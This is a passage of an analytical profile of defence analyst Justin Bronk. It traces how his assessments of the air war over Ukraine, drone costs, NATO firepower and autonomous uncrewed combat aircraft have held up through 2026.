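Western systems arrived, some on the day RUSI published the report, according to the Financial Times' *Ukraine receives air defence systems as Russia continues air strikes* (2022). In summer 2026, Bronk wrote in RUSI's *Four Years On* that most of the Soviet-era SAM systems have long since run out of missiles, so any new production was not enough to keep them operating. Their Western replacements are also short of missiles, partly because American and Gulf forces used so many Patriot interceptors against Iran.

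In March 2024, Chatham House still found the VKS unable to operate over Ukrainian-held territory. But Russian air power had become effective again in a way the 2022 report did not foresee. British intelligence, cited in Interfax-Ukraine's *Russia fails to generate effective tactical airpower in south in recent weeks*, said that in the summer of 2023 Russian jets were flying more than 100 sorties a day, almost always over Russian-held ground, and increasingly using ordinary bombs with attachments that let them glide.

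Russia began using glide bombs on a large scale that autumn. By the following March, Su-34s were reportedly flying a hundred or more bombing sorties a day (Ivashkiv, 2024, *Russians willing to lose aircraft in order to advance*). In 2026 they were dropping hundreds of glide bombs a week on Ukrainian positions and nearby cities. Keeping Russian jets behind the front had been enough to limit their effect in 2022, but it no longer was.

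His advice on the Shahed-136 has held up best. *Ukraine Needs Air Defense Assistance to Protect Hard-Won Victories on the Ground* (Bronk, 2022) describes this Iranian-designed attack drone as carrying a 20 to 40 kg warhead and costing around $25,000. Russia had fired more than 400 in about six weeks. They were easy to shoot down individually, but Ukraine was using up scarce and more expensive missiles to do it. Bronk recommended sending shoulder-fired missiles and radar-guided guns such as the German Gepard first, then cheap radar sights for the many older guns.

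By 2026, deep belts of mobile teams with guns, shoulder-fired missiles and interceptor drones accounted for most of the attack drones that Ukraine shot down. The report had not mentioned interceptor drones. Russia now builds more than 6,000 attack drones a month, and its newer jet-powered weapons have outpaced the cheap interceptors, as Robert Tollast wrote that November in RUSI's *Russia's New Cruise Missiles and the Rapid Iteration Trap*.

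The report favoured the Swedish Gripen as a Western fighter for Ukraine. Ukraine dispersed its jets among basic airfields to protect them from Russian missiles, and six people with two vehicles can refuel and rearm a Gripen on a road. Ukrainian pilots also usually had to launch missiles from low altitude, and the Gripen can fire the Meteor, which loses less range than most missiles when launched from there. In the BBC's *Ukraine war*, Bronk said that the F-16 needed long, pristine runways. He did not rule it out, and in The Telegraph's *Russian airpower could overwhelm Ukraine unless West steps in, experts warn* (2022) he said that F-16s and F-18s would also give Ukrainian pilots far better radars and missiles.

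A few months later he was more hesitant about the timing. He argued in *Why the West is reluctant to give Ukraine F-16s* that Russian SAMs would force Western jets to fly low near the front, where pilots have only seconds to find a target. The jets could shoot down cruise missiles and push Russian aircraft back, but would do little for Ukrainian troops in that year's battles. Supporting the jets might also take people and money away from tanks and SAMs that Ukraine needed sooner.

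Ukraine's first Western fighters, F-16s, arrived in mid-2024. When Denmark and the Netherlands promised theirs, Bronk questioned where the civilian contractors to help maintain them would come from, according to The Economist's *How soon will Ukraine be able to use its F-16s?*. Sweden would not consider sending Gripens until it had joined NATO, Breaking Defense reported in *Sweden says it’ll consider sending Gripens to Ukraine only after NATO membership*.

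Two years later Bronk rated the F-16s as easily the most flexible and effective fighters Ukraine had. They had destroyed well over 2,500 drones, so the runway problem had not kept them out of the war. He had also predicted that even a few Western fighters would have a disproportionate deterrent effect, but Russia's glide bombing has continued. Su-34s release the bombs about 70 km behind Russian lines, where the F-16s' missiles cannot effectively reach them. Bronk hopes that Gripens with Meteor missiles, expected in early 2027, will change this.

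### His view in 2026

In RUSI's *Four Years On*, Bronk writes that long-range attacks have overstretched both sides' air defences. Ukraine launches hundreds of drones at Russia several times a week, mainly at oil and gas sites. Few get through, but the sites burn easily and there are too many to protect. Russia has moved surface-to-air missiles away from the front to guard these sites, which gives Ukrainian pilots more chances to hit targets tens of kilometres behind the lines. In July 2026 a Ukrainian F-16 shot down a Russian Su-35, the first such shootdown to be confirmed, although the Su-35 has the better radar and longer-ranged missiles.

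He thinks the F-16s could achieve more if Ukraine's army-centred command gave their wing more freedom to plan its own missions. He found a similar fault on the Russian side in 2022, when information from radar aircraft usually had to pass through an army or district headquarters before it reached the fighters.

Bronk and Kofman ended their discussion in *The Air War Over Ukraine and Russia* (September 2026) by cautioning against applying this war's lessons to other conflicts. Bronk had given one reason for such caution in early 2023, when he pointed out that the Russian and Ukrainian armies rely mainly on artillery and armour, whereas NATO's armies rely on air support.

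## What does he argue about drones and autonomous combat aircraft?

Bronk blames some of the confusion about drones on the word. *Mass Precision Strike* (Bronk and Watling, 2024) notes that people use "drone" both for hand-sized aircraft that scout buildings and for the RQ-4 Global Hawk, which is about as big as a regional airliner and costs more than $100 million. Joyce makes a similar complaint in *Beyond the Buzzwords*, published on the Australian air force's website, and compares careless language to a fog over the battlefield.

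Bronk's own arguments concern three groups of aircraft:

- Small battlefield drones scout or attack near the front. They include first-person view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through the drone's own camera, often into a target.
- One-way attack drones, such as the Shahed-136, carry a larger warhead for hundreds of kilometres and explode on arrival.
- Uncrewed combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs) are armed aircraft without a pilot on board. Air forces call the ones designed to work with crewed fighters collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs).

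He doubts that battlefield drones or one-way attack drones can replace artillery, missiles and bombs. He has been much keener on uncrewed combat aerial vehicles (UCAVs), but in 2026 he wanted European governments to buy weapons for their existing jets first.

### Cheap, smart or fast

In September 2020 the Ministry of Defence published the Integrated Operating Concept, its account of how British forces should fight in future. It warned that expensive crewed equipment would become vulnerable to swarms of smart munitions that coordinate their own attacks, perhaps at hypersonic speed. Bronk and Watling (2021), in *Necessary Heresies*, objected that most countries could not afford enough such weapons to form a swarm. RUSI's announcement of the book's launch, *Recording*, summarises the argument as being that munitions can be hypersonic, smart or cheap enough to buy in large numbers, but not all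 three.

In his chapter "Swarming Munitions, UAVs and the Myth of Cheap Mass" (UAVs, or unmanned aerial vehicles, are drones), Bronk accepted that the technology could work. He cited, for example, Golden Horde, an American programme in which bombs working together hit four targets simultaneously in a test in early 2021. He expected such weapons, and reusable drones cheap enough to lose, to change how air forces fight, but he thought their advocates overstated both the performance and the savings. Air forces would have limited stocks, would have to choose targets carefully, and would still need ordinary combat aircraft.

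Three years later Ukraine built more than 2 million FPV drones in a single year, which makes "the myth of cheap mass" look like a poor title. The reasoning behind it has held up better. FPV drones are cheap because a human pilot steers them and chooses the target, so they are neither fast nor particularly smart, but an army can still do a great deal of damage with them.

### Why better drones cost so much more

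For *Mass Precision Strike*, Bronk and Watling tested most types of military drone that NATO countries own, inspected Russian and Iranian ones, and interviewed people who build, fly or shoot down drones. They complain about writers who credit a $2,500 quadcopter with abilities that would cost at least $80,000.

Longer range makes a drone more expensive because any added weight leads to more. A drone that flies further needs more fuel or a bigger battery, so it needs a bigger airframe, which takes more power to keep in the air and so uses more fuel. Designers repeat the calculation until the drone can carry as much fuel as it needs. A heavier warhead has the same effect. Batteries make the problem worse because they store far less energy than petrol for the same weight and do not get lighter as they run down.

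Making a drone resistant to jamming also costs money. Satellite navigation signals are weak and easy to jam. To navigate without them, a drone needs a gyroscope, a precise clock, and instruments for speed and height. Errors from these instruments build up during the flight, so the drone also needs a way to correct its position, such as a camera and a stored map. A radio that hops between frequencies is harder to jam than a simple one, but more expensive. A reliable satellite link needs a stabilised antenna that only larger drones can carry.

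Mobile phones have made ordinary cameras cheap. Thermal cameras for night flying cost more. Radar works through cloud but needs much more power and cooling.

Bronk and Watling give these prices:

| Weapon or drone | Approximate price | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with an anti-tank grenade | $800–1,800 | About one in five reaches a target |
| Lancet-3M, a Russian attack drone | $30,000 | Carries a 5 kg warhead about 35 km; two or three should destroy a vehicle without reactive armour |
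| Javelin anti-tank missile | $170,000 | Flies up to 4 km and nearly always destroys its target |
| Reconnaissance drone for finding targets 70 km behind the front | Up to $200,000 | Locates targets precisely despite jamming |

FPV drones are still good value on these figures. If one in five reaches a target, each hit costs $4,000 to $9,000. Even if it took five hits to destroy a tank, that would cost less than using two Lancets.

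Bronk and Watling argue against depending on FPV drones. Jamming made them unusable for large parts of the day, and teams often had to work 500 metres apart to keep their radios from interfering. These problems make it hard to send many drones to one place quickly, as an army needs to do when about ten armoured vehicles are advancing on it. Bronk and Watling estimate that 20 Lancet-type drones, costing $600,000 in total, could stop such an attack. They recommend that NATO armies buy a similar drone for under $40,000 and use it alongside artillery.

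### Should NATO copy Ukraine?

Bronk argues that NATO should not rely on masses of cheap drones for its own firepower. He gives four reasons in *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with ‘Drones’*, published in August 2025 in RUSI Defence Systems, the journal he edits. He was responding to the many Western officers, politicians and journalists who believed that drones were making tanks, artillery and fighter aircraft obsolete. He accepts that drones had become the main cause of Russian losses in men and vehicles, and he wants NATO armies to treat defences against Russian drones as a minimum requirement for going to war.

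Bronk considers Russia's defences against drones the strongest in the world. Russian units have jammers, nets, cages around their vehicles, and infantry trained to shoot at drones, and only a small fraction of Ukrainian drones reach their targets. Minefields also hold the Russians back, while artillery and missiles force them to spread out. He argues that if NATO neglected those weapons to buy drones, Russian troops would find the drones much easier to deal with.

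Jammers cannot affect drones guided through fibre-optic cables. Defense News reported that Russian FPV drones of this kind had devastated Ukrainian supply lines. NATO could use the same technique against Russia. The Strategist's *Not just drones, but massed swarms of them. Defences can’t cope* argues more broadly that the Australian armed forces could not withstand drone attacks on the scale seen in Ukraine and Israel. This is weaker evidence against Bronk, because Australia has not had Russia's years of practice against drones.

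Bronk also expects Russia's defences to keep improving, because shortages of soldiers and ammunition force Ukraine to depend on drones. Russia set up Rubicon, a specialist drone centre, in summer 2024. A year later, casualties among Ukrainian drone operators were rising rapidly as Russian forces found their hiding places and attacked them with artillery, glide bombs and drones. He argues that the more Russia concentrates on drones, the less it can prepare for NATO's traditional strengths. Yet his own work on Russian air defences suggests that Russia is preparing for both, since its SAM crews have learned to shoot down many Western missiles and glide bombs.

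Third, Bronk argues that Ukraine was slowly losing ground despite being one of the world's best users of drones. It had stopped large breakthroughs and inflicted huge casualties, but had not regained the initiative. Ukraine turned to drones largely because it was short of other weapons. In the first two years of the war, it inflicted its worst defeats on Russia with artillery, anti-tank missiles and infantry. Bronk reports that many Ukrainian commanders still prefer artillery and anti-tank missiles to drones for stopping an assault, because they respond faster and disable vehicles more reliably. FPV drones are better suited to wearing down an enemy over time on a front that hardly moves. NATO countries would buy fewer drones than Ukraine, more slowly, and with less experience of using them.

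Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, draws nearly the opposite lesson. According to a summary of his views in Odessa Journal by Anders Puck Nielsen, an analyst at the Royal Danish Defence College, Zaluzhnyi ranks drones with radio, computers and satellites as a revolution in warfare. He attributes two-thirds of Russian losses at the front to drones and thinks neither side can now gather a large force without being seen and hit. An FPV drone costs about a tenth as much as an artillery shell, so a poorer country can afford a war of attrition. Davis (2025) also argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that masses of cheap drones have undermined the traditional principle of concentrating force.

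If Zaluzhnyi is right that drones favour the defender, Russia's slow and costly advance is evidence of their power. Bronk does not show how Ukraine would have fared without them, and while a shortage of shells explains why Ukraine adopted drones, it does not show whether they are worse than artillery. However, the two-thirds figure does not show that artillery is dispensable, since artillery helps keep Russian troops dispersed. Ukrainian commanders' preference is Bronk's most direct evidence on this point, but he does not say how many commanders he spoke to.

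Andreas Urbanski, who has worked for Google and Airbus Defence and Space, argues in RUSI's *The Next China Shock Will Hit Defence* (August 2026) that if machines do most of the fighting in future, the strongest power will be the one that can combine AI with robotics and build the resulting machines by the million. Ukraine made around 4 million drones and robotic systems in 2025. By mid-2026, the Pentagon had received fewer than 3,000 of the 22,320 drones it had ordered under its drone initiative. China installed 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, against 32,200 in the United States, and makes at least 90% of the permanent magnets that drone motors need.

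Bronk and Urbanski agree that Western countries are slow to build drones. Bronk concludes that they should compete where they are already strong, while Urbanski thinks those strengths may stop mattering. Urbanski's case assumes that machines will do most of the fighting. But he cites a Council on Foreign Relations article on how Ukraine's drone innovation reversed Russia's momentum. If it did, Bronk can no longer use Ukraine's slow retreat as evidence in the way he did in 2025.

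Bronk argues that NATO should instead buy ordinary guided bombs, which cost $20,000 to $30,000 each and which he says no drone can match once aircraft can reach their targets. Factories can already make these bombs in large numbers, and one jet can drop several per flight. He cites Israel's air campaign against Iran, in which small drones helped clear the way for fast jets and larger armed drones. NATO could similarly use cheap drones as decoys and jammers. StormShroud, the first drone in the RAF's programme for such roles, entered service in 2025, according to UK Defence Journal's *MOD sets out RAF progress on autonomous systems*.

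Kofman supported him, telling Defense News that NATO's precision weapons, trained personnel and joint operations would probably matter more than being a "second- or third-mover" in drones. However, the price of a bomb does not include the cost of the jet, the pilot or the campaign needed to suppress Russia's air defences, which Bronk estimated in 2020 would take weeks.

Nielsen warns in his summary that NATO might never recover land lost in the Baltic states at the start of a war. He also thinks NATO is years behind Russia in using drones and should start training operators now. An army waiting for air support would have to hold the front with whatever it had, and drones might then be worth more than Bronk thinks.

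### The price of a long-range drone campaign

Bronk returned to one-way attack drones in 2026 in RUSI's *Order Missiles and Bombs to Increase European Combat Air Mass, Not Drones*. Russia and Ukraine were each launching waves of 250 to 500 drones a night. The simplest drones cost about $25,000, but a jet engine or jamming equipment can raise the price well above $150,000. He estimates that a wave of 500 can easily cost more than $35 million, as much as a salvo of advanced cruise missiles with far better warheads and a better chance of getting through.

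That estimate is based on an average of $70,000 per drone. A wave of only the simplest drones would cost $12.5 million, although more of them would probably be shot down. He adds that the launches require thousands of people to move, program and protect the drones, and that NATO countries would pay more for the same work.

Plichta (2025), in *Precise mass in action*, studied Ukraine's long-range drone attacks from June 2022 to January 2025 and found that they had done Russia serious harm, even though its air defences could shoot the drones down. He and Bronk disagree partly about targets. Bronk accepts that drones with small warheads do spectacular damage to oil and gas sites, but he doubts that they can do the same to most military or industrial targets. The drones have clearly been worth buying for Ukraine, which has few cruise missiles, but NATO countries could buy cruise missiles instead.

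### Uncrewed combat aircraft

Bronk has supported uncrewed combat aircraft (UCAVs) since at least 2020, when he wrote RUSI's *Combat Air Choices for the UK Government*. Britain was then planning a new fighter, Tempest, which later became part of the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP). He suggested making Tempest a cheaper uncrewed aircraft and buying more stealth jets in the meantime, according to Forbes' *Can The UK Afford To Develop Its Tempest Optionally-Manned Stealth Fighter?* (2020).

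He gave fuller reasons in RUSI's *The Global Combat Air Programme is Writing Cheques that Defence Can’t Cash* in 2023. He calculated that the Typhoon had cost its four partner countries about £100 billion to develop and buy, in 2022–23 prices. If a GCAP fighter had a similar total cost, Britain would need to contribute about £40 billion, and it had committed £2 billion. If the government would not pay for a fighter, he wanted it to build a small fleet of stealthy UCAVs to locate and suppress enemy air defences.

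Most of the savings would come from doing without pilots. An air force has to buy three or four fast jets for each one it can keep ready for operations, because crews need aircraft to train on and squadrons need time to recover. Training also takes up most of the jets' flying hours. Almost all UCAVs could be in front-line service, and they would need to fly only a fraction as often. Engineers could change the design between batches without retraining any pilots.

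Bronk proposed starting from Taranis, a British uncrewed combat aircraft demonstrator whose programme cost £185 million in total. Its weapons bays were never tested, so that figure is a poor guide to the cost of a finished combat aircraft. He also expected Britain to keep a piloted fighter to police its airspace.

By 2026 he thought munitions were more urgent than UCAVs and CCAs. In the RUSI commentary on missiles and bombs, he points out that Europe has well over a thousand modern combat aircraft but would run out of suitable weapons long before it ran out of jets or pilots. Britain's F-35Bs had no suitable weapon for attacking strong air defences until the government approved the purchase of American glide bombs. Each jet can carry eight of them. UCAVs and CCAs would need weapons too, so buying these aircraft first could make the shortage worse.

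Norway's order for 580 of these bombs was worth up to $293 million, or about $505,000 per bomb with training and support. That is still little compared with the cost of developing a new aircraft. The advice is compatible with his support for UCAVs in 2023, when he was comparing them with a much more expensive fighter.

Britain is pursuing uncrewed combat aircraft anyway. BAE unveiled Brontanax at the 2026 Farnborough airshow, and Bergs, in *Bridging Crewed and Uncrewed*, calls it the country's first collaborative combat aircraft. Aviation Week's *Brontanax Is Leading UK RAF Toward Autonomous Air Combat* reports that BAE paid for it and that it will give the RAF its first operational experience with such aircraft. BAE's investment spares the defence budget some of the development cost, but the RAF would still have to pay for a fleet and its weapons.

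Flying alongside crewed jets also makes the software harder to write. In a note to his 2021 chapter, Bronk compares the problem to that of driverless cars, which are easier to program to deal with each other than with human drivers. In The Economist's *Britain hopes drones will help it escape its defence-budget bind* (2026), his colleague Matthew Savill, RUSI's director of military sciences, calls the government's wider emphasis on autonomy "a bold bet".

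### How much should a weapon decide for itself?

Bronk argues in the 2023 RUSI commentary that a UCAV must be able to carry out its main tasks, including killing, without a human controlling it in flight, because Russian forces can detect the control link of a remotely piloted aircraft and block or override it, however stealthy the airframe is. Commanders could keep closer control outside war, but in war, he writes, a UCAV could attack any hostile fighter, radar or SAM battery that locked on to it "without fear that it might be civilian". The commander would be legally responsible for using it only in a mode that suited the situation.

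He wanted politicians to defend this openly, arguing that anti-ship missiles, loitering munitions and advanced cruise missiles can already select targets automatically. The United States had tested highly autonomous UCAVs as early as 2005.

Bronk chose an easy case, because civilians do not lock fire control radars on to aircraft. But friendly forces might do so by mistake, and the UCAV would have to recognise them without help. Bronk and Watling acknowledged a year later that the comparison with missiles also has limits. Drones can fly long distances in different directions, so autonomous ones are harder to make safe than older weapons were.

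Bronk has cited Brimstone, a missile made by the European company MBDA, as an example of how much autonomy weapons already have. According to The Telegraph's *Ukraine drone warfare reignites the race for killer robots*, he considered it the closest thing to a fully autonomous weapon in the Ukraine war up to that point. Soldiers give the missile an area to search, and it finds and attacks a tank or other vehicle there. Several Brimstones can communicate to avoid all choosing the same target. By contrast, an operator can designate a target for the Lancet drone, which then homes in on it by itself.

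Bronk and Watling go further in *Mass Precision Strike*, where they count even anti-tank mines as autonomous weapons "in principle". They warn that promising to keep a "human in the loop" severely restricts what drones can do, especially if governments write the promise into a law or treaty that they cannot easily change during a war. Supporters of a treaty would see binding governments in wartime as its purpose, because that is when people most need protection. Bronk does not appear to have taken a public position on the risks of AI beyond weapons.

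*This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) reported that a Swedish drone had chosen and bombed a target by itself within an area that a person had drawn on a map. The Brimstone missile already worked within similar limits, which supports Bronk's view that the principle is not new.

In 2024 he and Watling thought object-recognition software would be too expensive for the cheapest reconnaissance drones. If it becomes cheap enough for attack drones, jamming their control links will be less effective, which will weaken one of his main reasons for doubting them. The British government is counting on such progress and promises "AI-enabled swarms" in its Defence Investment Plan. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* cautions that people often invoke swarming with little understanding of what is possible today.
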